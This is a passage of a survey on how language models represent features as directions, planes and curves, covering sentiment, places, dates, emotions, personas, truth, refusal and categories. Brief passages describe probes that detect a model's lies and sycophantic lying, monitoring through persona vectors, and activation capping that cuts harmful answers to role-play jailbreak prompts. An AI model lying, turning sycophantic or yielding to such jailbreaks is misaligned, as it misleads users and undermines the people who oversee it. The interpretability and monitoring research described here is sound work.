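These models are now several generations old. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) ran a similar ablation on newer ones, using a direction that needed no labelled reviews. The method averages a model's activations over about 50 short stories for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then takes the first principal component of the nine averages. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a randomly chosen positive review scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen negative one 77% of the time. For a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences, the figure was 83%.

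| Model | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 99% |

(The last column applies the Pythia calculation to Radwan's accuracies, taking chance as 50%.)

Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average, although Radwan tried only three per model. Llama's small loss may understate how much the model uses a sentiment direction, because if the direction from the stories is slightly off, removing it leaves part of the difference between positive and negative reviews in place. Qwen3-8B's large loss also calls for caution, because a model that gives every review the same answer scores about 50%. Adding the direction during generation steered Llama and Mistral models. It did not steer Gemma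 or Qwen models, even though Qwen3-8B had the largest loss when the direction was removed.

The method also scored at or near chance in seven tests on categories, such as types of object. One principal component can capture a contrast that dominates the examples, such as pleasant versus unpleasant among emotions, but most sets of categories have no such contrast.

### Places and dates

Besides opposites such as positive and negative sentiment, a line can represent a continuous scale. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and took the activation at the last token of each. They fitted a linear regression to these activations to predict the coordinates or the date.

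The probe represents a place's position with two lines, computing latitude as w₁ · h + b₁ and longitude as w₂ · h + b₂, so each place is a point in a plane. Unlike the coordinates of the weekday circle, each of these means something by itself. Longitude fits a line imperfectly, since 179° east and 179° west are close together on the globe but lie at opposite ends of the line.

The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the true values that their predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At 60% of the depth of Llama-2-70B, the linear probes reached 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States, 0.84 for years of death and 0.89 for release dates, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Non-linear probes raised none of these scores by more than 0.02, which is good evidence that the information is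 available linearly.

A linear probe could predict a place's latitude even if the model had no latitude direction, only a separate direction for each country. The probe could add 46 times the direction for France, 36 times the direction for Japan, and so on, which would put every place near the middle of its country. The map would then come from the probe's training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in countries left out of training. The probe tended to put these countries in the right geographic direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for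 a learned map, and noted that features for groups other than countries could produce the same result.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the probes for places and historical figures on fixed word vectors, which involve no processing of context. The original study lacked this control. For places, averaged GloVe vectors reached an R² of about 0.5, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79, and they did about as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death.

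Most of the remaining accuracy comes from sorting places by country. Predicting the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than any model's score. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. For historical figures, no representation ordered people well within a century. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every probe did worse than predicting that continent's average position.

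After Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that country labels could linearly predict, a new probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what fixed word vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model has some information about position beyond countries and word associations, but it is much less precise than an R² of 0.88 suggests.

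Dates may also take up more than one dimension. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used 29,503 of the same songs, books and films. It fitted several functions of the release date, each with its own linear prediction from the layer 16 activations of Llama 2 7B. If an activation encodes several of these functions, the years form a curve through several dimensions, and a linear probe for the year captures only the curve's projection onto one line.

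### Numbers in the model's answers

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used activations to predict models' answers to numeric questions. A probe for latitude instead predicts the true latitude, which may differ from the model's answer. They asked models for the birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude or latitude of 1,000 well-known entities per property, and used partial least squares to relate each answer to the activation at the entity's name. This method builds a prediction from directions along which the activations vary together with the answers.

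In Llama 2 13B, seven such directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. Of the six properties, only elevation had a much lower R², at 0.43. Across the models, two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the best score, and two or three were enough to reach 80%.

The method predicts a birth year from a projection onto a single direction, although it needs two to six components to construct a good one. With k components, the prediction has the form c₁(w₁ · h) + … + cₖ(wₖ · h), which equals (c₁w₁ + … + cₖwₖ) · h, a projection onto one direction. The number of components is therefore not the number of dimensions that a birth year takes up.

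The interventions are more informative about dimension. Llama 2 13B correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Heinzerling and Inui moved the activation along each of the top six components in turn. Moving it along the fifth raised the answer from 1880 to 2012. Moving it along the first mostly raised the answer, up to 1941, but with a drop to 1619 along the way. For four of the six components, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the year was at least 0.87. The answer therefore responds to several directions, and there may be no unique "birth year" line.

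The effect of an edit isn't proportional to its size either. For the German town of Zittau, edits in one direction gradually lowered the population the model gave from 40,000 to 12,000, while edits in the other direction made it jump to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui call the representation monotonic because moving along the line preserves the order of the answers but not their scale. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

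### Emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the same tools to features that matter more for how chatbots behave. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they extracted a vector for each of 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers then averaged its activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

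The method gives each emotion one vector, so the question of dimension applies to the whole set. The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26% of their variance and the second for 15%. Among the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal (how intense it is) at 0.66. A single line therefore separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, but most of the variation among emotions lies in other directions.

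To test for a causal effect, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the vector for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted preferences beforehand.

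Sofroniew and colleagues had less success with a probe trained to recognize a character's underlying emotion even when the character hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with under 7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. The vectors that did work reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, and they found no direction for a lasting mood.

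van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction on two small open models, with nine stories per emotion. The first component's correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Arousal was less robust. Its correlation with the second component reached 0.45 and 0.41 on stories written by Gemma, but only 0.17 and 0.21 on stories written by Apertus, so the choice of stories mattered more than the choice of model.

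The valence direction also changed from layer to layer. In Apertus-8B, on its own stories, the absolute cosine between any two layers' valence directions was at most 0.49. In Gemma-4-E4B, on the Apertus stories, the first component's correlation with valence fell almost to zero within a few layers of its peak, while the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed. The model probably still represented valence, but outside the first component. Van der Ben and colleagues ran no causal tests, and they note that a steering vector from one layer may not work at another.

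Fixed word vectors are a useful control here too. Barenholtz used stories about 12 emotions in which the writer was not allowed to name the emotion. Averages of fixed word vectors still identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple embeddings to show a similar geometry. Prompts that differ in a single number give better evidence that the model does more than register vocabulary. When a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active in the late layers for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg.

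### Traits and the assistant persona

Persona vectors extend the method to character traits. The procedure, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from a plain-language description of a trait and takes the difference of means between two groups of activations. Subtracting the vector while the model runs can suppress the trait, and projections onto the vector can be used to monitor the model. Since a difference of means is always one direction, a successful persona vector shows that the direction is useful, not that the trait is one-dimensional. Later work on the Big Five personality traits extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, although five would be enough if the two ends were exact opposites.

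Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how many dimensions characters take up. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and averaged the activations for each role at a middle layer. Explaining 70% of the variance among the roles took 4 to 19 principal components, depending on the model. The roles' rankings on the first component had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. This component runs from fantastical characters to roles such as "reviewer", and the models' default assistant character is very near the "reviewer" end. On the other main components, the assistant is near the middle.

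For their interventions, Lu and colleagues used the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. They call this direction the Assistant Axis, and its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Instead of adding a fixed amount of it, they set a minimum:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

v is the axis and τ is the minimum projection. If τ is 5 and an activation's projection is 3, the formula adds 2v. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Applying this to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama cut harmful answers by almost 60% on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a harmful role, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the reported reduction may be somewhat too high.

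Even so, in Qwen 3 32B, a response's position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model then answered a harmful question. The axis measures how far the model is from its usual character, but not which character it has become. For example, the "angel" and "demon" characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

### Reasoning and recall: a direction that moved

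The main components of persona space were almost the same in Gemma 2 27B before and after it was trained to be an assistant. The direction that separates reasoning from factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B was much less stable. Stability matters for a training method called DiRL, which computes such a direction once, before reinforcement learning, and uses it as a fixed guide throughout.

Nabi found an average cosine of 0.45 between the directions before and after reinforcement learning, but the cosine varied greatly between layers. The directions stayed close in the earliest layers, while around layer 15 the cosine fell to 0.17. The activations also changed. The average cosine between an input's activations before and after training was 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last.

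Part of the instability may come from how easy the classification is. Even in the original model, the difference of means and the probe's weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.85, and about 0.73 near layer 15, although both separated the prompts almost perfectly. When two groups are that far apart, many directions separate them equally well, so high accuracy doesn't identify a unique one.

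The old direction may still be useful despite the cosine of 0.45. In the new model, the averages of the two groups differ along it by 45% of the full distance between them, which could be enough to tell the groups apart if they are compact. But the result shows that we can't assume a direction stays the same during training. Nabi ran no interventions, so we don't know whether the model used either direction.

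### How the cases compare

| Feature and model | Dimensions tested | Effect on behaviour | Transfer to new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello square, OthelloGPT | Up to 2 per square | Errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10 after flipping a stone | Over 99% accuracy on new games |
| Sentiment, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B | 1, 2 and 3 | 76% of above-chance accuracy lost (2.8B) | Patching effect falls from 110% on templates to 47% on real reviews (1.4B) |
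| Sentiment, Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models | 1 | 15%, 46% and 99% of above-chance accuracy lost | Direction from stories works on film reviews |
| Position of places, Llama-2-70B | 2 | Not measured by the probes | Error rises from 0.07 to 0.16 in unseen countries |
| Birth year, Llama 2 13B | 1 at a time, for 6 directions | Answer for Popper moves from 1880 to 2012 along one of them | New entities line up in the same order |
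| Emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 per emotion | Preference scores change by +212 and −303 | Vectors from stories respond to chat messages |
| Assistant persona, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | Almost 60% fewer harmful answers | Similar first component in all three models studied |
| Reasoning or recall, Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | Not tested | Average cosine of 0.45 after further training |

The effects in the third column are not on a common scale. Some tests remove a direction and others add to it, and a direction can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Only the two sentiment rows use the same measure, and their results range from 15% to 99%, partly because the studies found their directions in different ways.

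The second column has the weakest evidence. Of the causal tests in the table, only the 2023 sentiment experiment compared patching one, two and three dimensions. The interventions on newer models show that one direction has a large effect, but they don't show whether a second would add to it.

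## Truth, refusal and categories: from one direction to several

A dataset whose examples all vary in the same way can make a feature look one-dimensional even if the model represents it in several dimensions. For truth, refusal and categories, researchers found more directions when they used more varied data. But the extra directions did not always have different functions, so the number of directions doesn't reliably indicate how many functions there are.

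### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction separating true statements from false ones in the Llama-2 models. They used short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and read the activation at the full stop, where patching had shown that activations influence the model's later verdict. In the 13B and 70B models, the first two principal components of these activations separated true statements from false ones. Probes also transferred between topics. For example, probes trained on number comparisons classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

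True statements are often likely text, so the direction might represent likelihood rather than truth. Negated statements help separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities, but −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained to distinguish likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the correlation was negative, so likelihood alone does not explain the results.

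The causal evidence is weaker. Marks and Tegmark added the difference of means for truth to the activations of false statements and checked whether the model then labelled them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats the average false statement like a true one. In the 13B model, a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. But a direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same two tests. Both tests used only statements about Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95, so they can't separate the two well.

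### Why it failed on negated statements

Probes trained only on affirmed statements often failed on the same statements with "not" inserted. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with a second direction. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G points from false to true for both affirmed and negated statements, while t_P points from false to true for affirmed statements and from true to false for negated ones.

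To see the effect, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The four means are then as follows.

| Statement | Mean activation | Dot product with (1, 2) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (affirmed, true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (affirmed, false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (negated, true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (negated, false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

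The difference of means for the affirmed statements is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2) and separates those statements perfectly but ranks the negated ones in reverse. Fitting to all four means gives (2, 0), which works for both kinds. The problem can't be detected from the affirmed statements alone, because their two means always lie on one line.

The cosine between the directions fitted to affirmed and to negated statements depends on the relative lengths of the two vectors. If t_G has length g and t_P is perpendicular to it with length q, the cosine is (g² − q²)/(g² + q²). It is negative when t_P is longer (−0.6 in the example), zero when the lengths are equal, and positive when t_G is longer. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally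 aligned.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a cosine of −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which would make t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G if the two are perpendicular. These studies usually report AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Vicidomini's direction for affirmed statements scored 0.981 on new affirmed statements but 0.079 on negated ones, on which the general direction scored 0.954.

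Calling this a two-dimensional representation of truth is slightly misleading. The product τp is 1 exactly when the statement, with any "not" removed, is true. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its product is 1 because Paris is in France. The second direction may therefore represent how closely the city and the country are associated, a feature that Marks and Tegmark had already suggested. If so, the model has two one-dimensional features, one for truth and one for association.

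Like the colour of an Othello stone, truth is the product of two features, in this case association and polarity (whether the statement is affirmed or negated). No linear probe could read truth from those two features alone. If a linear probe can read it in both affirmed and negated statements, an earlier part of the network has combined the two features.

### Whether two directions are enough

Bürger and colleagues tested for further dimensions at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. For each of six topics, they averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, then centred each pair of averages on zero. The two averages in a pair are then exact opposites, so each pair adds at most one dimension. Affirmed statements could therefore span up to six dimensions, and affirmed and negated statements together up to 12.

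For affirmed statements, the first principal component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained slightly more than 60%, and had cosines of 0.87 and 0.93 with t_G and t_P respectively. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" raised the maximum number of dimensions the method could find to 24, but produced no large third component. This is good evidence for two shared directions, because the method could have returned many more.

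Up to 40% of the variance lies outside the two directions, and after Bürger and colleagues removed both, a linear classifier could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. Each topic probably has some truth-related structure of its own.

A classifier built on t_G and a separate polarity direction was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics, no better than the 94.5% of logistic regression trained on both polarities. Most of the benefit on unseen topics came from the wider training data. On 104 replies that the model gave in role-playing scenarios, about half of them lies, the classifier was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Later slides for *Truth is Universal* give the classifier's accuracy on these replies as 93.8%.

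### The number of directions changes with the layer

More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmed statements and tested them on negated ones for the same six topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The test was lenient, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. They also probed each model at only one layer, so in a weaker model the truth directions for affirmed and negated statements may align at a later layer.

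As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for truth within a single topic then scored 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. The direction therefore comes from training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines this process in a minimal transformer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmed statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negations of those statements, but probes in the middle layers classified the negations well. Over this range, the share of truth-related variance explained by t_P fell from about 0.38 at layer 7 to about 0.33 at layer 12, while the share explained by t_G rose from about 0.1 to about 0.33. After layer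 12, t_G explained the larger share.

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 of a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the computation, which fits the order Marks and Tegmark saw. One direction dominates early, two matter about equally at layer 12, and a direction different from the first dominates later.

Probes are worse at detecting truth that takes several steps to work out. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the same task with two cities, which a model can solve by checking two facts separately, scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues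 didn't check whether the model could answer these problems, so it may have been unable to solve the hardest ones, leaving no correct answer for a probe to detect. The harder statements were also longer, which could also have lowered the scores.

The prompt also affects the direction. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in some layers. Instructions of this kind also made the directions more general, and probes trained on one-step sums then transferred perfectly to statements about cities.

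### General and specific truth directions

A low cosine similarity between two probes is weaker evidence for separate representations than it seems. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Classifiers for different tasks had little similarity and transferred poorly between tasks. But transfer between two datasets can fail even if a third direction works for both. For example, the direction learned from affirmed statements fails on negated ones, even though t_G works for both.

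In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but they performed close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

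They also proposed a better way to compare probes. For probe directions w_A and w_B, they compute

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, but the new measure gives 0.995, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. In the experiments, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The near-perfect result is less surprising than it looks. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good classifier will also classify well.

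Ying and colleagues conclude that there are general truth directions, specific ones, and ones that work for some kinds of truth but not others. To find the general ones, they ran iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on all the datasets together. The first of five perpendicular directions had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the dataset, and the next ones were also accurate. However, INLP can return more directions than are needed to represent a feature, so the experiment doesn't show that general truth has five dimensions.

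A general truth direction might also exist only in the probe, which could add up separate directions for different kinds of truth, as a latitude probe could add up separate directions for countries. A steering test on Llama-3.1-8B weakly supports this explanation. Across 1,024 factual questions, most of the specific directions raised the model's odds of favouring a right answer over a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced those odds by about 7%. The evidence is weak because these effects are small and the questions tested only factual knowledge, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophancy.

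On a mixture of two datasets, Vicidomini's axis, the direction along which true and false versions of a sentence differed most, had an AUROC of 0.638, while a full linear probe reached 0.841. The probe also uses a single direction, so the gap shows only that the axis was not the best one, although Vicidomini takes such gaps as a sign that truth needs more dimensions for some material.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that across 16 models, the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites and span a low-dimensional subspace. Its probes distinguish more than two classes, which allows a second dimension to appear. With only two classes, the difference of means for "true" is always the exact opposite of the one for "false".

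### Refusal: many directions, one effect

Researchers first reported that a single direction governs whether a chatbot refuses a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, grouped roughly by category. However, steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused.

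Both findings can be true geometrically. The typical cosine between two of these directions in Gemma 2 9B was 0.4 to 0.6. Unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 can each be the sum of a shared component of length 0.71 and a component of its own. Moving an activation the same distance along any of them then moves it equally far along the shared component. If the measured behaviour depends only on that component, the directions have the same effect on it. They can still differ in other effects, and Joad and colleagues found that they mainly changed how the model refused.

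### Categories as triangles and tetrahedra

The directions for truth and refusal are found by contrasting two groups, but "animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents each such feature as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category with k members is then a simplex, a shape with k − 1 dimensions whose corners are the members' vectors. Three members form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. The proof of this result assumes that the model can give the members any combination of probabilities.

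The theory predicts that the difference between a child category's vector and its parent's vector is perpendicular to the parent's vector. For example, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0), "bird" (2, −0.5, 0.87) and "fish" (2, −0.5, −0.87). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". The three child vectors form a triangle, and moving from "mammal" to "bird" stays within the plane of that triangle, so the first coordinate, which represents "animal", remains 2.

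The number of dimensions a hierarchy needs is the sum of the dimensions needed for each split. An example tree from Park and colleagues divides organisms into animals and plants, animals into mammals, reptiles, birds and fish, and mammals into dogs, tigers and elephants. The three splits need one, three and two dimensions, or six in total. Six is also the most that the tree's seven endpoints can span, so the hierarchy organizes the dimensions without reducing their number, whereas the circle of weekdays fits seven points into two dimensions.

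Park and colleagues found the predicted geometry in Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only a model's last layer. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same perpendicularity and shapes appear almost everywhere, even where they should not.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

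Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the search to intermediate layers and to names longer than one token. They used prompts such as "Osaka is part of" to estimate a linear map from the activation for "Osaka" to a later activation for "Japan". Each level of the hierarchy in each of five domains had its own map. They approximately inverted these maps to get a direction for each parent, then assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation.

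They tested the maps on branches left out of training. For example, they fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations that the model already knew. As a baseline, they used the average activation of a parent's children as that parent's direction. They intervened by subtracting the old parent's direction and adding the new parent's, and counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels.

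| Domain | Accuracy of averages | Accuracy of linear maps | Successful interventions with the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41% | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 89% | 65% |
| Organizations | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 44% | 72% | 57% |

The gap between the last two columns was larger in Qwen3 14B. On relations known to all four models tested, its maps assigned organisms to the right parent 80% of the time, but only 12% of interventions succeeded. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations affecting its predictions may not be linear.

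The inverted map gave the best results when limited to about 150–250 dimensions, out of 3,000 to 5,000 in the models. Separating the 263 country-level parents in the location data could take up to 262 dimensions, so this range is not the dimension of a single "hierarchy" feature. The best size also depends on the method. Inverting a map divides by its singular values, and the later ones are smaller, so adding dimensions amplifies noise. The scores could therefore peak before the map includes every relevant dimension.

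The maps also show why estimates of a feature's dimension can depend on whether the feature is being read or changed. A map fitted on one domain often assigned children to parents fairly well in another, but interventions with it succeeded much less often, and almost never in some pairs of domains. The subspaces that the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within them. The interventions suggest that each domain has its own set of directions, although a single shared set might seem enough to explain the classification results.

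The arrangement of concepts looks similar across these separate subspaces. Concepts cluster by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and often spread out by level within each branch. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this kind of geometry to word statistics. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes with a method that tracks clusters and loops in a set of points. The distances between domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a domain and nouns from ordinary text. But the nouns' activations came directly from the model, whereas the points for each domain had passed through an inverted linear map. Some of the similarity between domains may come from that shared processing. Passing the nouns through the same kind of map would show how much.

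## Circles, helices and other curves in small subspaces

A feature that takes up two dimensions, such as a place's position, could be two separate one-dimensional features. To show that a feature needs more than one dimension, researchers have to rule this out. They also have to check whether the model uses the shape they found.

### Features that can't be split

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines a feature with d dimensions as a function that assigns d numbers to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits those numbers into two groups, a and b, that are either separable or a mixture. Separable means that a and b are statistically independent:

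p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

A mixture has the form

p(a, b) = w q(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) r(a, b)

where δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. A share w of the inputs then uses only the dimensions in a, and the rest follow some other distribution r that doesn't overlap with it. If no rotation and shift gives either form, the feature is irreducible.

Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, and dog breeds with one direction each as a mixture, since a dog normally has only one breed. A feature whose activations are spread evenly around a unit circle is neither. It is not separable because the coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, but 1 or −1 when the first is 0. It is not a mixture because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which have zero probability,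 so no part of the distribution is one-dimensional.

Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, so a high index means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around some line. The band extends to a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

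Taken literally, the formula for a mixture also covers seven exact points on a circle, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the distribution. Noise spreads out real weekday activations enough to avoid this, but if the spread is small, the mixture index will still be at least 29%. Whether any activations lie between the days therefore matters for the definition. The definition is also purely statistical, so a feature can satisfy it without affecting the model's output.

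### Finding the weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and training penalizes it for using many directions at once. The penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns many directions spread around a circle and uses one at a time than if it reconstructs the circle by combining a few directions. A circle should therefore appear in the dictionary as a group of directions with high cosine similarity to their neighbours.

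The search connects every pair of dictionary directions whose cosine is above a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. The researchers also used spectral clustering. For each cluster, the search reconstructs the activations from that cluster's directions alone and computes the two indices on pairs of principal components.

In GPT-2, the search gave 1,000 clusters. On a score that multiplies the separability index by one minus the mixture index, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranking is more a check on the indices than a discovery. The ranking also depends on how the indices are combined, since another method put the months 105th. In Mistral 7B, the search found circles for weekdays and months.

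Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few other interpretable cases. They may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. The calendar features therefore don't show that features that need more than a single line are common.

### What the circles do

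The month prompts, such as "Four months from January is", are similar to the weekday prompts described earlier and use 12 months and 12 durations. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for both features but does no better than guessing, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. The two larger models failed when the same problems were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

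For each prompt, the researchers moved the activation to the position of each of the other days or months on the circle, which gave 294 patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, both kinds of patch had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, though the result was less clear for months.

These patches used circles fitted with the help of labels, but the plane the autoencoder found without labels worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the original answer's score minus the new answer's averaged −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the fitted one. When Engels and colleagues reused both planes at layer 6, the average was still −2.32 with the autoencoder's plane but 0.03 with the fitted one, so the fitted plane no longer made the new answer score higher on average. This is good evidence that the weekday plane is not just a product of fitting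 a circle to labels.

They also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, from its centre to twice its radius. The day Mistral 7B then used in its answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if distance from the centre represents how strongly the day is present.

### From circles to manifolds

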